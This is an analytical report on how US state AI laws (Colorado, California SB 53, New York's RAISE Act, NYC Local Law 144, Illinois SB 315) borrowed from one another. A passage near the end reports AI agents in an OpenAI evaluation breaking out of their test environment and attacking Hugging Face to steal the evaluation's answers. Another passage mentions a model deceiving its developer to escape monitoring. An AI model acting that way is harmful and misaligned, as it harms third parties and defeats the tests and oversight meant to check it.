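Some changes fix problems that people had described in detail. In 2024, small developers told Rodriguez that the law might apply to them if another business used their tools to build a harmful product. The new act exempts developers who do not know that anyone is using their product for important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*. In 2025, a banking lobbyist warned that the revised bill would make banks send a notice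 every time they blocked a suspicious card payment. The new act excludes fraud prevention. Legislators could see that these changes were sensible without watching the first act fail in practice.

The loss of the duty of care is much harder to describe as a repair. Suppose an employer's software rejects 60 percent of older applicants and 40 percent of equally qualified younger ones. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to check for that gap every year. Under the new act, each rejected applicant can ask for an explanation and a human review, but none can see the other applicants' results. Existing laws against discrimination still apply, but somebody has to discover the gap before using them. The new act does cover results, as PYMNTS says, but only those of individual cases.

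Colorado removed the duties most likely to have produced evidence for other states. Annual reviews and reports of discrimination could have shown how often the AI systems covered by the law treat groups differently and how much it costs to check. The replacement bill, as introduced, instead required the attorney general to report each year, from January 2028, on enforcement actions. Those reports could show whether companies send the required notices, but not much about how common discrimination is.

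The working group's unanimous support is evidence that the revision improved the law, because its members included civil-rights and labour groups that wanted a strong law. But the members were negotiating as the start date approached, after two failed revisions and with a governor who had wanted changes from the beginning. They may have thought the new framework was better, or only better than what they would get if they refused. Rodriguez's comments on the first act at the signing fit either explanation. He said "It was pretty aggressive" and added that he may have been a little ahead of his time (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

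### Pressure from Washington

Meanwhile, federal politicians were trying to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill. Polis publicly supported the ten-year moratorium, according to EPIC, while Weiser was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed it.

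President Donald Trump then turned to the courts and federal broadband money against state AI laws, in an executive order of December 2025. According to Proskauer, the Justice Department's intervention in xAI's case appears to be the first federal attempt since that order to strike down a state AI law. An official quoted by the Justice Department (2026) called laws like Colorado's a way to "infect" products with "woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion. The department did not argue that Colorado's act had failed in practice.

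This kind of federal pressure is coercion rather than learning or copying. A successful moratorium would also have ended the states' experiments before they produced results.

The order of events counts against federal pressure as the main cause of Colorado's retreat. Polis asked for a simpler law in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. Rodriguez proposed dropping the duty of reasonable care in April 2025, about a year before xAI sued, and the working group published its framework three weeks before the lawsuit. Some evidence does point to federal pressure. The state passed the replacement within three weeks of the Justice Department's intervention, and PYMNTS's *Colorado Eying Possible Do-Over of Landmark AI Law* (2026) noted that the working group's proposal was closer to the Trump administration's priorities than the original act.

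Federal pressure may have affected the votes more than it affected the text. A revision that could not get out of committee in 2025 passed the Senate almost unanimously in 2026. The agreement on liability probably explains much of the difference, but legislators also knew by then that keeping the old act would mean defending it in court against the federal government.

### Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

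The test of timing shows that other states could not have learned from the effects of Colorado's first act. Their lawmakers could still learn from its politics or copy its text.

Virginia's HB 2094 was similar to Colorado's act, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. The similarity is poor evidence that Virginia copied Colorado. By June 2024, three weeks after Polis signed SB 24-205, Virginia's legislature had already ended its session, leaving a similar earlier bill, HB 747, in committee. That bill assigned separate duties to developers and deployers and required impact assessments before a system's launch and after major upgrades. According to Iyer, Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored HB 2094, described consulting a Portuguese official about the EU's risk categories. She and Rodriguez were both on the steering committee of Maroney's multistate group. The two states therefore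 had common sources, and either could have written much the same bill without the other.

In his veto message, Youngkin predicted lost jobs and investment and a heavy burden on small companies. Businesses had made the same predictions in Colorado, but that does not show he was drawing on Colorado's experience. A Republican governor sceptical of business regulation could have reached this view without it.

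Texas changed its bill the most. Giovanni Capriglione's first version, HB 1709 of December 2024, would have placed duties of care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, much as Colorado's act did. In March 2025 he replaced it with HB 149, which deals mainly with government use of AI. It bars private companies from developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove that intent. Simon thinks the industry weakened the bill until violations of its remaining provisions would be nearly impossible to prove.

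The change is consistent with political learning. Capriglione could see that Colorado's governor wanted to rewrite the act and that the state's technology companies were fighting it, and he removed the part that had caused the most trouble. But Texas companies had the same objections and could raise them with him directly. To show that Colorado's experience led to the change, a researcher would need a record of Capriglione or his colleagues citing it as a reason. His work with a Texas think tank suggests that at least some of the text came from within the state.

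Governor Lamont of Connecticut first threatened to veto Maroney's AI bill before Colorado had passed anything, so Colorado's troubles did not cause his initial opposition. Maroney tried again in 2025, and the Senate passed a reduced bill that then failed. The state's 2026 law, SB 5, covers fewer kinds of important decisions than Maroney's original bill, concentrating on hiring and leaving out areas such as lending. It also covers subjects that Colorado's act did not. Since 1 October 2026, for example, employers who give official notice of mass layoffs have had to disclose whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Connecticut's legislators had two years to watch Colorado's disputes and may well have learned from them, but they learned more directly from their own two failures what their governor would accept.

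The clearest use of other states' experience was in Colorado. At the 2025 hearing, Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association told senators that Colorado was still the only state with such a law, and that other states had shelved their versions or seen their governors veto them. She called this a "big concern" for Colorado's competitiveness and asked for a delay until the end of 2026, as KUNC reported in *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025). Her argument appealed to political learning, because the vetoes showed that the policy was unpopular with governors, and to competition, because companies would have 49 other states to choose from.

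Opponents of similar laws elsewhere now use Colorado as a warning. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (Colorado Sun, 2026), an opinion piece published in June 2026, cited the estimated loss of $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, told states considering a similar law that it would cost Florida's economy $38 billion. Although these figures are all forecasts, and the Colorado ones come from the Common Sense Institute's model of an act that never took effect, a legislator who read either piece might think that Colorado had tried the policy and suffered for it.

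### The replacement as a model

No major AI law in another state has so far copied SB 26-189, the replacement for Colorado's AI Act. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 two weeks after Governor Polis signed the Colorado bill, and both laws rely heavily on telling people when AI is in use. Colorado's working group had published its framework in March, so Connecticut's drafters could have seen it. But Connecticut did not adopt the central feature of Colorado's law, a single set of rights for decisions in seven areas from education to insurance. The Illinois law that followed in July regulates frontier AI developers and has little in common with Colorado's.

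California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new act. Zweifel-Keegan calls the two states' thresholds for coverage vastly different. That difference could be useful, since two large states will be applying different rules to similar decisions, if the xAI case allows Colorado to enforce its rules. Most state legislatures begin their 2027 sessions within weeks of that date, so any that adopt Colorado's new act next spring will again do so before anyone can report how it works.

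## Why did New York's frontier AI law end up so close to California's?

Like Colorado, California rewrote its first ambitious AI bill without seeing it in operation. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, including a way to shut the model down. The bill also required outside audits, created a state board to write further rules, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat offence, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that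 came next.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He then asked three scholars to lead a report on how the state should regulate AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

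### The evidence in California's expert report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the best candidate for learning in this case, because California's government asked what the evidence supported after its first bill had failed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues had no state frontier law to evaluate, and they considered the science of testing AI too immature to supply anything like the controlled trials that guide medicine. They therefore used "evidence" broadly, to include test results, simulations and historical comparisons.

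Most of the test results came from AI companies. In February 2025 Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards to keep it from helping people with basic technical training obtain weapons of mass destruction. By May it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. These results were a reason to think the risks were growing, but nobody could tell from them whether any law would reduce those risks.

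The historical cases came closer to evidence about regulation. From 1966, American cigarette packs had to carry a one-line warning that smoking might be hazardous. Tobacco companies had lobbied for it in place of stronger warnings, although their own research had confirmed the harm. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the weak warning prevented larger changes in smoking. They also report that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. They infer that companies should publish what they know about risks, and that someone independent should check it.

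The cigarette label rule had real effects, so California's lawmakers had some experience to learn from, but it was loose evidence for an AI law. Bommasani and colleagues chose two industries that had hidden what they knew, and they warn that AI companies may not have the same motives. The cases support disclosure in general, but they don't show whether a developer should have three days or fifteen to report an accident.

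Bommasani and colleagues also proposed passing laws that produce better evidence. If developers have to disclose their tests and report accidents, legislators will know more when they next revise the rules.

### Recommendations that reached SB 53

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was meant to put the report's recommendations into law. The table compares the main ones with the final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

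| Recommendation | SB 53 |
| --- | --- |
| Developers should disclose risks and safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Third parties should evaluate safety | Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but need not hire any |
| Whistleblower protection could cover dangers that break no law | Covers specific and substantial dangers, but only for employees who work on safety incidents |
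| Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to | Adopted |
| Lawmakers should be wary of thresholds based on a developer's size | The main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| The state should be able to update thresholds and replace the measures behind them | A state department recommends new definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them |

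The legislature took some of SB 53's findings directly from the report. One of the report's eight principles describes whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as "key instruments to increase transparency". SB 53 repeats that sentence but omits third-party evaluations.

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to the committee's analysis, the legislature dropped them "to address opposition concerns". For the same reason it raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed the bill, also used the report. They quoted its warning about thresholds based on a developer's size and argued that the bill would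 miss small companies with dangerous models.

California's lawmakers therefore used evidence to choose what kind of law to write, but then dropped independent checking, the part that the tobacco and energy cases supported best. They also learned from the politics of SB 1047 what a governor would sign. They could not learn whether its mandates worked, because nobody had tried them. The new bill had no ban on risky releases and no state board. Anthropic, which supported the bill, praised it for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates."

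SB 53 also had some support from practical experience. According to its findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic similarly wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did. This is evidence that the duties were feasible, but neither the findings nor Anthropic's letter showed whether the frameworks had made any model safer.

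California's Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September. The three leaders of the expert group said the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Newsom's office called the law a model for the nation.

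### The act New York passed first

By then New York's legislature had passed its own frontier bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The state Senate passed it almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, five days before California's experts published their final report, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

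When Bores introduced the bill, he wrote that AI developers needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The legislature removed the third-party review and the whistleblower protections before the bill passed, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Bores's office believed that New York's labour law already covered most of those protections. The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no whistleblower section, although Cooley and the California committee both describe the act as if it did.

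The RAISE Act was closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to the law California eventually adopted. It used SB 1047's two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, and it banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them.

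The act also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Lapowsky reports that the sponsors wanted to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way. The provision might not have worked as intended, because it still applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

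California's drafters could also have borrowed from New York. Bommasani and colleagues cited New York's bill, and the committee analysed SB 53 alongside it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as mirroring the New York measure. Some of the resemblance probably comes from SB 1047, the earlier California bill, since Wiener wrote both it and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act shares so much with it.

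### From redline to signature

A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can negotiate changes called chapter amendments. The governor agrees on the changes with the sponsors and legislative leaders, then signs the bill as it passed. The legislature then introduces a second bill that makes the changes. The amendments can correct a technical error or replace almost everything, and the governor has a strong bargaining position because he or she can veto the bill instead.

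Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to its limit when she proposed replacing the bill's text with SB 53's. She sent the proposal to the legislature on 9 December 2025, six months after the bill passed and eleven days before her deadline. A person who had seen it told Lapowsky that the message was to take it or leave it.

The sponsors got some changes. Hochul's draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, as in California, but the agreed version restored the original act's 72-hour deadline. It also created an office to oversee developers. But the sponsors failed to save the ban on risky releases or the threshold based on computing costs, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

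Hochul signed the original act on 19 December, with a memo that made her signature conditional on the agreed amendments. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The bill repealed the article that the legislature had passed in June and replaced it with a new one.

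The table compares the act as passed, SB 53, and the amended act in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; universities' research is exempt |
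| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
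| Whistleblowers | No section | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous channel inside large companies | No section |
| New office | None | None; the existing Office of Emergency Services receives reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers pay for and which can write rules |
| Duty to report on updating the law | None | Yearly from 2027, on the main definitions | Yearly from 2028, on any part of the law |

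### Shared wording

The final texts of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act match in structure as well as vocabulary. Each lists the same ten subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover, in the same order, and each defines a critical safety incident with the same four items. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That phrase appears in both laws but not in the version of the RAISE Act that New York passed in June.

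Other matches are less informative. Both laws require "a short and plain statement describing" the incident, but New York's June text already contained those words. It also defined a model weight in almost the same words as SB 53. A computer comparison of the two final laws would count these passages as text that New York took from California, although New York had them first.

Most of New York's legislative findings are also the same as California's, according to *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026). New York copied these findings, so they are better evidence of California's reasons for acting than of New York's.

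New York edited the text in places. California's law requires developers to describe how they approach risks, while New York's requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle them. Under California's law, a developer can set its own reasonable schedule for sending the state its summaries of risks from models it uses internally, but in New York the new office has to agree to the schedule.

### What New York could have known

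SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Hochul had proposed copying it 23 days before that date, and she and the sponsors had agreed on a deal 13 days before it. They therefore could not have based their choice on the law's results in California, whatever they thought of the law.

The amending bill passed after SB 53 took effect, but legislators introduced it only five days into the new year. When Hochul signed it, the California law had been in force for less than three months, and California's first public summary of incident reports was not due until January 2027. Legislators voting in March could have looked at the first documents companies published under SB 53, but they were already carrying out an agreement from December.

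New York could still have learned from the evidence behind SB 53, and its final law does include the disclosure and incident reporting that the experts recommended. But the earlier version of the RAISE Act was closer to their advice on one important point. The experts had cautioned against using a company's general size to decide whom to regulate, citing DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. The earlier version measured what a company spent on training AI. Hochul replaced that with California's revenue threshold, which leaves out a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold very little. If she had rewritten the act because of the experts' report, this is one of the last provisions she would have changed.

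### Why Hochul chose California's text

Hochul gave uniformity as her reason, saying in a statement quoted in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Axios reported that AI companies had urged her to bring the act closer to SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer think the result shows that states can regulate frontier AI without overwhelming developers with conflicting rules. Singer was one of the two lead writers of California's expert report, so he has some stake in its influence.

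A common standard is a sensible goal, and it explains why Hochul would want California's definitions and reporting forms. It doesn't explain the lower fines, because cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million saves companies no paperwork. The ban on risky releases also wouldn't have required a second set of documents from companies that already assessed their models for California. Lapowsky points out that developers already had to follow SB 53, so repeating it in New York would mainly let another attorney general punish them. Hochul could have vetoed the bill if she had only wanted companies to face one standard.

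#### Industry pressure

Lobbying explains the weaker provisions better. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. In the week of Hochul's proposal, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) called Leading the Future launched an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. The group claimed in the advertisement that the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

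One of Lapowsky's sources, who disliked Hochul's proposal, had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared her, but this was a guess. The advertisement and the proposal came in the same week, and it is unclear from published accounts which came first. Bores, who was on the other side, had also recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson said donations did not affect her decisions. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that she never publicly explained the shift, and suggest that she probably saw SB 53 as less likely to provoke the industry.

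Lapowsky's sources also claimed that Hochul had gone further than the local industry wanted. They said the trade group Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's during negotiations, but Hochul's draft ignored those preferences. The sources were anonymous and Tech:NYC declined to comment, so the claim is hard to assess. If it is true, Hochul was not simply accepting demands from New York's companies. She might have been responding to national companies, or she might have taken California's law whole because it was finished and another governor had already signed it.

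Whoever persuaded Hochul, New York also adopted four concessions that California had made to lobbyists who opposed SB 53. These were a higher revenue threshold, a narrower definition of a safety incident, a rule that a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and an exemption for misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. New York's legislators had voted for none of them in June. They would have got a rather different law if Hochul had copied the earlier version of SB 53, which still had audits and fines of up to $10 million.

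#### Federal preemption

The threat of federal action may explain the similarity, but the evidence for this is almost entirely timing. Hochul made her proposal just as President Trump was promising the executive order against state AI laws. Some people had suggested SB 53 as the basis for a national standard, and a law shared by two large states might have had a better chance of surviving, or of influencing what Congress wrote. Hochul complained about the lack of federal leadership, but she said nothing in her public statements about choosing California's text to protect the law from Washington.

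Copying SB 53 would also have been an odd way to avoid federal opposition. Phillips-Robins and Singer recall that a leaked draft of the executive order named it as an example of a burdensome state law, although the published order did not mention it. The provision that lawyers think most useful in court came from New York and was already in the June text. It limits the act to models with some connection to the state, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes could help the act survive a claim that it interferes with commerce elsewhere.

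#### California's standing

Newsom's signing statement described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California had reason to expect others to follow, because it has most of the leading AI companies, a large legislative staff and a report by well-known scientists. A governor who adopts its law can gain some of the authority that these give it. Hochul's phrase about leading tech states groups New York with California, as one would expect if New York were emulating it.

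A governor might also say this after choosing a text for other reasons. In her other public remarks, Hochul presented New York as a leader that was "setting the national standard" for AI regulation. There is no record of her or her staff arguing that SB 53 must be good because California had passed it. Emulation is plausible, but there is more specific evidence for industry pressure, although most of it is circumstantial.

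### The sponsors' improvements

Bores and Gounardes present the outcome as a partial victory. Bores said they had moved the law beyond SB 53 and proved that California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes called New York's law the strongest in the country and said they had fought back against an industry trying to write its own rules. An announcement on the Senate's website, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists the new office, the fees that pay for it and the more detailed safety plans among the protections that go beyond California's.

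Some of these differences place burdens on developers that they would not have chosen. Large developers must file a statement that identifies their main owners, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's expenses. If Hochul's only aim had been to spare companies a second set of rules, she would have had little reason to agree to these requirements. The sponsors had enough influence to add requirements beyond those in California's law, even though they could not keep most of their own bill.

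The shorter reporting deadline matters less than it appears, because New York combined it with California's definition of an incident. Under the June version, if hackers stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, the developer would have had 72 hours to tell the state. Under the amended act, as in California, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's regulator will hear about a theft with those results up to 12 days sooner than California's, but it may not hear about other thefts at all.

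The new office could narrow that gap, because the amended act lets it consider additional reporting requirements and write rules. No California agency has that power under SB 53. New York's June version didn't grant it either, so the sponsors gained a regulator that might be able to strengthen the weaker statute they agreed to.

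## When evidence from a working AI law existed, did later lawmakers use it?

Two American AI laws were already in force when legislators elsewhere acted on the same subjects. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, in July 2023. California's SB 53, on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026, six months before Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law.

### New York City's bias audits

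Local Law 144 covers software that uses AI or statistics to help employers choose whom to hire or promote. Before using such a tool, an employer must have a bias audit from the past year and tell candidates about the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). An independent auditor must carry out the audit, and the employer must post a summary on its website.

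The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's selection rate (0.4) by the men's (0.5) gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

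The city's rules also limit the audit requirement to employers that rely on a hiring tool's output alone, give that output more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use the same software and only one might need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

### Evaluations of the law

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

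The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The researchers wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using automated tools for its New York City jobs.

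Employers also had a financial reason not to publish their audits. Fines could reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published audit with bad results might help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the ACLU, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. Some employers had erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and the missing data could greatly change the results. Suppose that, in the example above, the tool had also rejected 50 applicants who hadn't stated their sex. If they were all women, the impact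 ratio would be 0.53 instead of 0.8.

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

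The department said there was no evidence that many employers were breaking the law, and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. But it fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It also agreed to consult the city's technology office and to examine tools in use. It would not set up a process to look for violations without a complaint.

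These reviews showed how the law's design worked in practice, which could help a legislator drafting a similar bill, but none could establish whether the law had reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues thought the department had no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the comptroller found that it had the power and rarely used it. A legislator who believed the first account would write stronger powers into a bill, and one who believed the second would give the agency more money or staff.

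### Later bills on hiring

By early 2024, New York City had gone six months without a complaint under its AI hiring law. That June, MultiState's *What States Have Learned from NYC's AI Hiring Law* counted 31 bills on AI in employment in eight states. Most followed the city's template of notices combined with bias audits or impact assessments. MultiState wrote that state lawmakers were applying the city's lessons so that companies would not ignore their bills, but it quoted no lawmaker saying so.

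The bills it describes give mixed support to that claim. New York's SB 7623 would have required employers with at least 100 staff to provide notices and conduct impact assessments. It would also have let employees see and correct their data, and banned retaliation. Those protections would have helped people who already knew about a tool, but would not have stopped an employer from deciding that its tool was exempt. Some of the 31 bills may also predate the city's first results.

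Illinois went further than Local Law 144, which only made employers publish statistics. In 2024 its legislature passed HB 3773, which barred employers that use predictive software from rejecting applicants, in certain contexts, because of information such as their race or postal code. The city's experience might have suggested this change, but Illinois also had its own experience to build on, because it had regulated AI analysis of video interviews since 2019, two years before the city passed its law. Pennsylvania's HB 1729 would have made employers get an applicant's consent, an idea from the video interview laws of Illinois and Maryland.

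The vague definition persisted in different wording. Workday's phrase "controlling factor" is open to much the same argument as New York City's rule about the factor with the most weight. Colorado's 2024 act had a broader definition and also placed duties on the companies that develop the tools, which New York City's Local Law 144 does not. However, Connecticut's bill shared both features, and neither state's sponsor is on record attributing them to problems in New York City.

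By the time Colorado replaced its act in May 2026, the comptroller's findings had been public for five months. The state dropped impact assessments, and its politicians mainly cited cost, liability and the burden on business. Few employers in New York City had published audits, which could have supported either dropping the assessments or keeping them with better enforcement. The city's experience is still relevant to Colorado's unfinished rules on how much an AI system must influence a decision to be covered.

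### California's first year under SB 53

SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review, describes a bargain in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state gets enough information to check them. Scott Singer was again a lead writer, so the account is sympathetic.

Legislators elsewhere could read companies' safety frameworks soon after California's law took effect. They could learn less from incident reports, because the state's first public summary is not due until January 2027. No fine under the law appears to have become public.

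The best test of the law's reporting rules was an attack by OpenAI's systems. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to the evaluation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part.

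At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. Scott Wiener thought Newsom had been wrong to choose SB 53 over SB 1047, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

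In this case, lawmakers had a specific failure to respond to, because a law that requires companies to report critical safety incidents had not covered hundreds of AI agents attacking another company. Newsom responded in September with an order telling state agencies to develop stronger rules. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures, as well as apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI.

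The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power for the state to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

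The proposal to widen incident reporting responds directly to the gap Snow described. The other proposals are older. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the September order revived parts of SB 1047, which had included a shutdown requirement. The incidents gave Newsom a reason to reconsider ideas he had rejected, but they did not show that those ideas would work. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the changes as an improvement on a successful law, and its title does not mention a gap.

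On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 to revise SB 53. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the bill would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, strengthen enforcement and cover models trained with a tenth as much computing power. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, writes that it implements the state report's recommendations and sometimes goes beyond them.

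California learned from its own law here, so this is not yet a case of learning spreading between states. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident much as California does, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not have to be reported there either. Both states could now amend their definitions before most of the duties in their laws take effect.

Some reviewers of the three laws want tougher rules, but another review, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

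### What Illinois took and what it added

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 five weeks before the hearing on the OpenAI attack, so its drafters could not have used Snow's testimony. Most of the law comes from California and New York. The table draws on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Provision in Illinois SB 315 | Where it appeared before |
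| --- | --- |
| Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | California and New York |
| Safety framework, and a report with each new model | California and New York |
| Protection for whistleblowers, with an anonymous channel inside large companies | California |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New York |
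| Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New York |
| Statement of ownership, and fees to pay for oversight | New York, but Illinois requires renewal every year instead of every two years |
| Yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028 | In neither law |

Where California and New York differed, Illinois usually chose the stricter rule. That could be a sign of learning if, for example, California's 15-day deadline had led to late or useless incident reports, but California had not published any figures on its reports. Illinois may simply have combined the stricter parts of two laws that companies were already preparing to follow.

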